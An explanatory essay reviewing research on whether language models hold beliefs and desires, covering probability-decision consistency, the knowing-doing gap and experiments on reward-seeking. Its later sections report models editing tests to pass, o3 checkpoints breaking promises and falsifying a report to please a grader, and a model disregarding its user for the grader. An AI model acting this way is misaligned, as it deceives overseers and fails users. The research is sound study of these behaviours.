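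Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number from 0 to 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They could not observe this number, so they inferred it from the answers. With enough freedom in how belief turns into answers, one number could "explain" any behaviour at all, so they restricted it in two ways. The model's stated probabilities had to average out at its belief, and its chance of choosing "yes" had to rise with its belief. In their formula, the odds of a "yes" are

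[ (*z* / (1 − *z*)) ÷ (*t* / (1 − *t*)) ]^β,

where *z* is the belief, *t* is the level of belief at which the model says "yes" half the time, and β is a positive number that measures how sharply its choices change around that level.

Suppose *t* is 1/3. If the model's belief is 0.4, the first ratio is 2/3 and the second is 1/2, so the number in square brackets is 4/3. The model then answers "yes" 57% of the time if β is 1 and 76% of the time if β is 4. If its belief is 0.2, it answers "yes" 33% of the time if β is 1 and 6% of the time if β is 4. A model that applied the threshold perfectly would have an extremely high β.

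Wilder explains in a blog post that such restrictions matter because a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Predictions of its behavior therefore have to go through an interpretable process, in which what the system does makes sense given what it supposedly believes.

### A threshold, a cost and a bet

One of the patients was a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. Smolin and Wilder wrote their instructions in matched sets of three. In one set, the first instruction was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. In the second, missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person. In the third, the model was offered a bet that would win 2 points if the man had the disease and lose 1 point if he did not.

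Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to the man having the disease. Under the second instruction, screening has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and not screening has an expected loss of 2*p*, so screening is better if *p* is above 1/3. The bet has an expected gain of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is positive under the same condition.

| Belief | 33.3% threshold | Expected cost of screening / not screening | Expected gain from the bet |
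|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Do not screen | 0.8 / 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | Screen | 0.6 / 0.8 | +0.2 |

The payoffs make the same choice best in both cases, so a model that screens the man under the first instruction but declines the bet is responding to the wording or to something about betting. Smolin and Wilder also used sets in which a missed case counted 4, 9 or 19 times as much as a false alarm, giving thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

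### How well the belief predicted the answers

After fitting their formulas to some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder tried to predict the models' answers to others. They inferred the belief from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, which would happen half the time by chance. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models' answers were much harder to predict.

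A harder test was to predict a kind of decision that the formulas had never covered. For example, an observer might learn how a model responds to thresholds and costs, then predict which bets it will accept. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate, even when the new kind of instruction also came from a new domain. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

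Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive success of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, the stated probability alone would rank over 86% correctly. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a fairly good way to measure whatever guides its decisions in these tasks.

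The weaker models showed strong framing effects, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice under another instruction. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this difference reasonable. They found little such difference in the strongest models, whose decisions came closest to the instructed thresholds.

Even a model with framing effects may have something like a belief. Suppose it says that an event is 60% likely but declines a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, although the bet is worth 0.8 points on average. If it reliably accepts the same bet whenever it says 80% or more, its decisions still follow its stated probabilities, but on a different scale. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that they don't reliably convert into numbers. Their figures may also make some of these models look better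 than they are, because the analysis included only cases in which a model gave all 16 answers in the required format. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 63% of the Werewolf cases.

### What the instructed payoffs leave open

These results are good evidence that strong models have something like beliefs, meaning estimates that depend on the case and guide many different choices. A model need not store these estimates between conversations. The models reasoned before answering, so a model could work out a similar probability each time and compare it with the threshold the instructions implied.

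The results are much weaker evidence about desires, because Smolin and Wilder specified the payoffs in the prompt, never revealed whether the patient had the disease, and gave no reward. The model's decision without guidance comes closer to showing its own preference. A model that recommends screening whenever it thinks the chance of disease exceeds 10% acts as though a missed case were nine times as bad as a false alarm. But it may have learned that trade-off from medical guidelines in its training data, and state-dependent utility can distort the beliefs from which an observer infers the trade-off. There is some evidence that such default trade-offs persist despite instructions. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to revert to the preferences that best fit their stated probabilities and decisions, instead of adopting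 the ones a user had specified. This could reflect a desire or a habit, and telling them apart would require changing what the model's choices achieve.

### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test of whether a stated probability is the belief behind a decision. If it is, it should contain all the model's information about the outcome that matters to the decision. An observer who knows the stated probability should then learn nothing more about the outcome from seeing the decision.

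Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model also diagnoses 40 of the patients with the disease. If 20 of those 40 have it, but only 10 of the other 60 do, the diagnoses contain information about who is ill that the stated probabilities left out.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They took 200 cases from each task and repeated each question five times. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. For the decision, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

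All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers trained a separate program to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then let it use the model's decision as well. Adding the decision reduced the program's error by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% to 6% for the other models. For heart disease, the average reduction across all four models was 16.3%.

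Noise may explain some of the missing information. A model given the same case in two conversations may reach slightly different estimates, and an observer learns more from two imperfect estimates than from one. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating every answer as a noisy sign of the belief. When they applied a version of the same test to the belief inferred from all 16 answers, highly capable models' decisions added little information about the outcome, with an average relative violation below 5%. The two studies measured the violation differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

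Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others the data were consistent with no shift, and Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever sometimes shifted in the wrong direction.

Neither test requires the experimenter to know what the model wants. Yamin and colleagues allow for any agent that roughly maximises some expected utility. The agent may make random errors or give up some utility to stay close to its default behaviour, as in fine-tuning with a KL penalty. But they assume that the value of a decision depends only on the decision and the patient's real condition. Without that assumption, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the model likes giving that answer to that description.

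They proved that if a model passes both tests, its answers are indistinguishable from those of some nearly rational agent that really has the stated beliefs. This doesn't prove that the model has those beliefs, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by mean squared error, a proper scoring rule. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their answers no more than they did when asked the original question again, while Llama 4 Scout changed its answers substantially. The stability of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 is consistent with either caring about the score or simply reporting a belief, because under a proper scoring rule a model gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes.

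### Bets against a stated confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) found a much larger mismatch. The study tested seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test, the models bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at 0.25. At that price, a dollar on heads returns $4 if the coin lands heads, or $2 on average, so betting everything on heads maximises expected winnings. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did this, and only the small Gemma model bet on tails.

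The models did much worse on real forecasting questions. Pal and colleagues asked them how likely various events were, then gave them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side favoured by its own stated or measured confidence, and the GPT models chose the other side more than half the time. The bets weren't random, since a model told to maximise the logarithm of its money instead of the amount usually chose the same sides.

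One possible explanation is that the models bet on whichever outcome they considered likelier, regardless of the price. Suppose a model thinks an event has a 60% chance and the market price implies 90%. The model should bet against the event, because a dollar on "no" returns $10 if the event doesn't happen, which averages $4 by the model's own estimate. A model that backs the likelier outcome would bet on "yes". The fair coin can't reveal this mistake, because neither side is likelier. Learning the market price might also raise the model's estimate, but the model should still bet against the event as long as its estimate stays below 90%.

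Pal and colleagues found similar inconsistencies outside betting. In one experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Models may reasonably differ in how unsure they must be before searching, so the researchers checked only whether each model searched more often when its confidence was lower. Most did, but the relationship was moderate, and there was almost none for some combinations of model and confidence measure. In another experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at defending answers they were confident in and giving up the others, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller models.

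Models whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to be only slightly more consistent in acting on that confidence. The average correlation between the two was 0.17 across the seven models. That figure is rough because there were so few models, but it suggests developers can't assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its estimates.

A model's choices can also fail to match its stated confidence when it is allowed to decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10 and declining scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than about 91% confident. At 70% confidence, answering loses 2.3 points on average. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but keep answering even under severe penalties, as though there were almost no penalty for errors. Smolin and Wilder's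 strongest models did respond to how serious an error would be, but their decisions concerned a patient, a game or an experiment, not whether to answer. Models may have a habit of answering questions that affects their choices only when one option is to decline.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

A model's probabilities can also conflict with one another, regardless of its decisions. Suppose a model estimates that half of all patients with a certain profile have a cough, that 40% of those with a cough have an infection, and that 20% of those without one do. Its estimate for infection in the whole group should then be 30%. Yamin and colleagues ran checks of this kind and found that the models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the real frequencies. No model was consistently best, and those that did well on the decision tests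 did not necessarily do well on these checks. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) also measured inconsistencies in models' probabilistic beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder cite their work as evidence that such beliefs can violate the rules of probability.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the coherence of a model's probabilities depends heavily on how the experimenter asks for them. When models gave related probabilities in separate conversations, they often violated basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent when they gave the same probabilities within one dialogue. But a model can see its earlier answers in a dialogue and may fit later ones to them, so coherence there is weaker evidence of an underlying belief than coherence across separate conversations. The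 paper also found that models updated their probabilities poorly when they had to answer without reasoning first.

People also give probabilities that often conflict, and they still have beliefs, so such errors don't rule out beliefs in a language model. But the errors do limit how precisely anyone can infer a belief from a single probability.

### Can training on reward close the gap between knowing and doing?

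Some of these mismatches might disappear if developers rewarded models for the results of their choices. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Gemma 2, an older family of open models. On each of 50 turns, a model could press one of several buttons with different average payoffs. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method is a standard way to balance trying new buttons against using good ones. It adds a bonus to each button's average payoff so far, and the bonus is larger for buttons the player has tried less often, so untried buttons come first.

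The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion weights, to write out the method, calculate each button's score and then act on the result. It identified the best button correctly in 87% of its calculations. But it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The researchers call this the "knowing-doing gap". The gap may partly reflect a strong preference for immediate rewards rather than a failure to act on a belief, because the benefit of trying a new button comes only later.

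The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, had a different problem. If one button appeared often enough in the record of earlier turns, the model chose that button up to 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. Someone predicting how the record would continue might do the same. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from training on existing text. Their sample prompt may also encourage it, since it includes an instruction to maximise total reward but ends with the question "What do you predict next?"

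They then fine-tuned the models with 2 and 9 billion weights on the rewards from the buttons. Both made better choices overall. When the record repeated a button no more than ten times, the smaller model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that button often after many repetitions. This is a fairly direct case of reward training moving a model away from continuing a pattern and towards choosing what earns reward.

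It is less clear how far reward training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues conclude that it did, but they measured the gap in the 27-billion-weight model, which they did not train on reward, and the paper's main text gives no before-and-after figure. Training on examples of the UCB method brought the 2-billion-weight model close to the method's performance, so a model can learn to explore without reward. The researchers leave frontier models, the most capable available, to future work.

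*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap before and after training in three models that read both images and text. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the model can lift cups before it answers where the cylinder is. Before each action, it writes down which answers it still considers possible. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, it should write "cups 2, 4" and lift another cup. Before training, the models often wrote that several answers were possible and then guessed anyway.

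Rewarding only the final answer doesn't teach this well. A guess at cup 4 is right half the time, but lifting cup 2 first would reveal the answer, so a model that maximised its expected reward would lift cup 2. Training, however, strengthens a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. On average, models trained this way became less accurate.

Sin and colleagues instead used the simulator to calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the model had seen, then scored each action against those probabilities. Lifting another cup scored close to 0, while guessing cup 4 scored about −7, wherever the cylinder was. The main version of the training scored only the model's action, not its written belief.

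On turns where the models lacked enough evidence and had written down several possible answers, they still answered 3% to 68% of the time before training, but only 0.1% to 2.2% of the time after it. Accuracy rose by 17.1% on average across three sets of tasks, two of which the models had not seen in training. It rose because the models waited for more evidence before answering. Their written beliefs did not become consistently more accurate, and when they answered with the same amount of evidence as before, they were right no more often.

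Training on a suitable reward can thus make a model's actions consistent with its written beliefs without improving those beliefs. The written belief may still not cause the action. The model might have learned to recognise directly from the images when it has too little evidence to answer, so that its written belief and its action agree because both depend on the same evidence. An experimenter could test this by editing the written belief before the model acts, for example by changing "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4", and checking whether the model then answers too early.

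### Changing beliefs in Twenty Questions

In the game Twenty Questions, a player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden object, so an experimenter can track how the player's beliefs change with each reply. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked these changes by recording, after every turn, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct object. For example, if the object is a zebra and the model gives "zebra" a probability of 1/8, learning that the object has stripes might raise this to 1/4, an increase of 0.69 in the natural logarithm. The paper found that Qwen3 models, a family of open models, had trouble updating their beliefs even when it controlled for question quality. After fine-tuning, models made coherent updates that they could not make before. Fine-tuning can also mean training on examples, so this result doesn't show that reward was responsible.

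*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) used the same kind of change in probability as a reward. It first checked whether the measure was informative, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The probability of the correct object rose more in games the models won. The models also won more games when the experimenters generated eight possible questions on each turn and kept the one that raised this probability most. Choosing questions this way requires knowing the hidden object, so it serves only to check the measure.

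Rewarding belief changes also lets a model earn reward by raising the measured probability without learning more about the object. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* reports that tracking this probability can help detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended. But that check becomes less reliable if training also rewards increases in the same probability, because training could then raise it even when the evidence doesn't support the increase.

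## Do language models trained on reward act in order to obtain it?

Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot with a grader that gives higher rewards to computer code with explanatory comments. The chatbot ends up commenting all its code. The rewards explain how it came to do this, but they don't show what makes it write comments now.

### Four explanations of one behaviour

The chatbot may be reward-seeking, meaning it writes comments because it believes the grader will reward them. It may have another goal that training reinforced, such as making code easy for users to read. It may have a habit that no goal explains, so that writing code triggers writing comments. Or it may be predicting what a certain character, perhaps a conscientious assistant, would write.

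The chatbot would earn the same reward in training under any of these explanations. Once it believes that the grader and the users want different things, its behaviour should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Why the chatbot writes comments | It learns that the grader now rewards code without comments, but users still want them | It learns that users now want code without comments, but the grader still rewards them |
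|---|---|---|
| To get reward | Stops | Continues |
| To help users | Continues | Stops |
| Habit | Continues | Continues |
| Predicting a character | Does what the character would do | Does what the character would do |

A chatbot with a habit would need more training to lose it, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they would no longer eat. Prediction is harder to test because the result depends on which character the model predicts. A model that predicts a conscientious assistant would keep writing comments for the users' sake, but one that predicts an AI obsessed with its score would do whatever the grader rewards. The explanations can also overlap. A model might want reward only as a means, for example to stop its developers from changing its other goals. It would then do what the grader rewards for as long as it thought the grader could affect it.

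### Training in a false belief

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This includes a model that wants the grader's approval as a means to something else, but not one that merely earns a lot of reward.

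The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and training manuals. In one experiment, the first copy's documents stated that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer longer for-loops. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often each copy used comprehensions when writing code. For the open models in the study, they fine-tuned each copy on about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The documents described only the parties' preferences and never how AI models behaved, because a model might simply imitate behaviour described in its training documents.

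Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much easier than training the model to believe it, but a model is unlikely to believe a prompt that claims OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. A capable model may also recognise the statement as part of a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants to see. In one transcript, a model appeared to put users first, but it chose their preference because it thought graders would reward that choice. Training in the belief removes the obvious clue that the model is being tested, although the researchers worry that future models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

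The two parties need opposite preferences because a model that wants to help users may otherwise take the grader's preference as a sign of what users want. It can't reasonably do so if it believes that users want the opposite. A model made a similar inference in early experiments, when the documents described only one party. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership. It read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

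To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but the method's record on models with known targets is still imperfect.

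### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, versions saved at different stages, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, they made 36 fine-tuned copies, covering three choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The law served as a control because it should have little effect on how a model writes code.

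On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other parties. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was less clear on some tasks. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, for example, the researchers estimated only a 0.17 probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown.

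The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also ran a version about honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but its supervisor will grant access only if it promises never to use the tool. The model can keep its promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint had read that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had read the reverse.

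| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, made the promise and broke it. In a second task, where the model can succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, the difference was also small at the early checkpoint and much larger at the late one.

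The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents. So believing that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model far more honest. One would expect this if the model already assumed that graders want the task finished.

Later checkpoints might just be better at remembering the documents. All four checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning while coding. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a party's preference. The grader's advantage still grew, although this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on the ten sets of tasks added for o3. The advantage also grew when they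 compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning. They have not yet tested whether a model that is better at programming simply associates coding style with graders, which they could do by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two more models, versions of the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests meant to check their work. Højmark and colleagues gave them the same documents, which didn't mention this trick.

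When the documents reversed the preferences, the share of answers using comprehensions shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. Learning only to edit test files would not explain a change in how the models build lists. Redwood already had the impression that its version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more strongly than its version of Kimi, which gives the results some independent support.

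A habit can't explain these shifts, because a habit would not depend on who prefers which coding style. Mere exposure can't either, since both copies read about both styles. The results fit a model that wants the grader's approval, but they also fit one that treats the grader as the authority on what counts as a correct solution, or one that predicts the behavior of a character who does. Reinforcement learning could have made any of these more likely. Knowing which is true would help predict what the model does when it believes no grader is watching.

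### How this differs from making a reward worthless

The experiment resembles the outcome devaluation tests on rats. In both, the subject learns something new away from the task and then returns to the task, where it receives no reward that could retrain it.

But devaluation changes how much the animal values an outcome, whereas the documents changed only which behaviour the model believed would earn approval. The experiment is therefore closer to changing the link between an action and its result, which Heyes and Dickinson used as a test for belief. The evidence for a desire is whose preference the model follows when the grader disagrees with someone else.

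A closer equivalent of devaluation would train the model to believe that scores no longer matter, perhaps because the developers delete them unread, without changing its beliefs about what the grader likes. A model that wanted high scores only to protect itself from further training should then stop following the grader. A model that wanted approval for its own sake might continue, and a model acting from habit would too. Illness makes the pellets themselves repellent to a rat, but it is unclear what would make a grader's approval repellent to a model.

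Training a belief into a model also changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour, and each open model received about 1,150 updates. Højmark and colleagues assume that these updates changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the copies with the original models on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that very capable systems trained on reward generally won't pursue reward itself, though many people have expected them to. Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" is stricter than Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking. Under Turner's definition, a robot that has learned to put rubbish in a bin is a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose reward without binning any rubbish over binning rubbish without reward.

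Turner starts from the fact that a policy gradient works even if the system being trained doesn't represent the reward. When a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in the bin, most of its computations at the time concern rubbish, so the reward mainly strengthens those. Suppose the robot later discovers that a person gives the reward by pressing a button. Its training hasn't strengthened any computations aimed at the button, so it has no particular desire to press it. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing away rubbish.

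Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward, so it need not produce systems that seek reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, rewarding a system for reaching the goal also favours systems that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but humans care about many other things.

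Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a separate model of the environment. It allows for weaker, secondary desires for reward, and it doesn't analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. That omission matters a great deal now, because language models are trained on text about graders and rewards before they receive any reward. If a model's reasoning about a problem includes reasoning about the grader, and the solution succeeds, training can strengthen that kind of reasoning by the same process that strengthens the robot's computations about rubbish.

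Thinking about the grader is also useful in many tasks, while a trick for sorting lists is useful in only a few. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on thinking about the grader. Turner had considered a similar argument and replied that varied training selects equally for doing the rewarded tasks themselves. Both points seem right, so the outcome depends on what is easiest for a given model to learn.

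Evidence from humans gives each side some support. People learn partly through a reward system in the brain, and some become addicted to drugs that act on it. Turner accepts this as evidence that a system can come to want reward for its own sake. But most people who know about such drugs avoid them, often because they care about things that addiction would ruin.

*Two notions of a goal* addresses the dispute by distinguishing target states from success metrics. A target state is what a system acts to bring about, while a success metric measures how well it has done. People learn from feedback and choose actions at the same time, but a system whose weights are fixed after training only chooses actions. Reward can therefore be the success metric in training without being the system's target state afterwards.

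The o3 results count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to their graders. But they don't refute Turner's narrower claim, because the tasks didn't force a choice between reward and finishing the task. In the promise experiment, finishing the task also earned the reward. Another test in the same study comes closer to forcing a choice. A user asks for an odd number, but text attached to the request shows a grader that rewards even numbers. In one transcript, a late o3 checkpoint explicitly disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. In the study's targeted tests of reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. That is often enough to worry a developer, but Turner's definition requires a reliable preference. Doing what a grader rewards is also different from trying to control the reward number,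 for example by rewriting the program that calculates it.

The same results also count against the view that any system trained on reward must want reward. The early checkpoint had also been through some reinforcement learning, but its honesty depended much less on what it believed about the grader. Reinforcement learning appears able to produce very different degrees of reward-seeking.

### Inferring desires from polite speech

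Some researchers approach desires from the other direction, starting with choices and working out which combination of aims would explain them. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with politeness. Their method uses a mathematical model that psychologists had already fitted to people. Someone has baked a cake that a speaker privately rates from one to five stars, and the speaker picks one of eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The probability of picking description *u* when the true rating is *s* is proportional to

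exp(α [*w*₁ × information(*u*, *s*) + *w*₂ × kindness(*u*) + *w*₃ × image(*u*)]).

"Information" is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating. "Kindness" is the number of stars the listener will expect, on average. "Image" measures how well the description conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights *w* show how much each aim matters, and α shows how consistently the speaker picks the best description.

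Suppose the cake deserves one star and the speaker can call it only "terrible" or "not amazing". This simplified example ignores image and sets α to 1. After hearing "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.3 and expects 2.3 stars. A speaker who gives information a weight of 0.8 and kindness a weight of 0.2 scores "terrible" at 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.06 and "not amazing" at −0.50, and says "terrible" 64% of the time. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the scores are 0.77 and 1.25, and the speaker says "terrible" 38% of the time. Murthy and colleagues did the reverse and inferred the weights from the models' answers.

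Versions of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted this balance in the expected direction, and by more than they do in people. The researchers also tracked smaller open models through fine-tuning, using two base models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. This suggests that some of a model's apparent aims come from its earlier training on text. However, the experiment used the same reward model throughout, so it doesn't show how much a different reward would have changed those aims.

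The basic question asks the model to predict what someone else, the speaker, "would be most likely to say". Murthy and colleagues also used versions that addressed the model as the speaker or as an assistant. But because the weights change so easily with instructions, they may describe the character a model has been asked to play.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and start on the one they picked, so the choices had consequences. In one experiment, models could do a set number of items or twice as many. The items were either tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger for more capable models.

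In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They generally preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, making ethical judgments or recommending products. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. Nearly every model's favorite set of questions was one the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they want.

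Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, yet the models choose less of this work. But a model that wanted reward might also choose a shorter list of tedious items. If it gets each item right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of completing 80 items without an error but only a 20% chance of completing 160. Metaphors have no single right answer, so making a list of them longer adds less risk. A model that wanted reward would also have reason to avoid telling people unwelcome truths, since those people might give it a low rating.

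A model that prefers questions matching its own free writing may simply be picking the question whose answer is already most probable for it, rather than acting to obtain reward. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could train one copy of the model to believe that the grader rewards long lists and another to believe that it rewards short ones, and then offer both the same choice.

### Paying for a preference

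A choice between two tasks shows which one a model favours, but not how much it would give up to get it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested this with models from Anthropic. They first asked each model many times what it would most like to talk about. Then they let it move between four virtual rooms, one each for letters about its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism. The model toured all four rooms before choosing. The researchers later added costs and rewards to see whether these changed where it went.

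The models' stated preferences generally correlated with their behavior, more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if several independent measures agree, they probably measure the same thing. The correlation is good evidence of a consistent pattern, but the measures may not be fully independent, because a model predicting a character who loves philosophy would both say it loves philosophy and enter the philosophy room.

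Other experiments have found many cases in which a threatened penalty makes no difference. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested several models with stakes such as deletion, shutdown or closer oversight. It classified many combinations of model and stake as showing no trade-off, and in a number of them the model's behaviour did not vary at all. Such a model may not care about deletion, may care so much more about its task that none of the threats is large enough, or may not believe the threat. A model has little reason to think that a sentence in a prompt will lead to its deletion, which is why Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models.

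Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to make models work harder by offering them things the models had said they preferred. The offers had no reliable effect. People often make an effort to get what they want, so this is some evidence that a model's stated preferences don't motivate it as human desires do, at least when the reward is only a promise in a prompt.

### When rewording changes the choice

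One objection to all these experiments is that a model's choice may change when someone rewords the question or swaps the order of the options. A desire should depend on the options themselves, not on how they are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between risky options were consistent enough, within limits, to fit a stable utility function, but that their preferences still changed with how the options were presented. Tagliabue and Dung gave models a questionnaire about their wellbeing and found that the answers generally changed when they changed the prompt but not its meaning.

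An experimenter can measure an effect of position and remove it. Wang and colleagues found large position effects in several models and used a formula in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are

(*a* − *b*) + *c*,

where *a* and *b* measure how much the model likes each option and *c* is the advantage of coming first. When A comes second, *c* counts against it. If *a* − *b* is 1 and *c* is 1.5, the model picks A 92% of the time when A comes first but only 38% of the time when A comes second. The position matters more than the preference here, and an experimenter who used only one order could draw the wrong conclusion. But a model with no preference would pick A 82% and 18% of the time, so by using both orders the experimenter can still detect a preference for A.

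This correction shows that a preference can exist alongside a bias, but the model's choices remain biased. Predicting what it will do in a particular conversation requires knowing the wording as well as the preference. People are sensitive to wording too, so it is reasonable not to expect perfect consistency from a model. That comparison is less convincing if harmless rewording often reverses a model's choices between options it supposedly feels strongly about.

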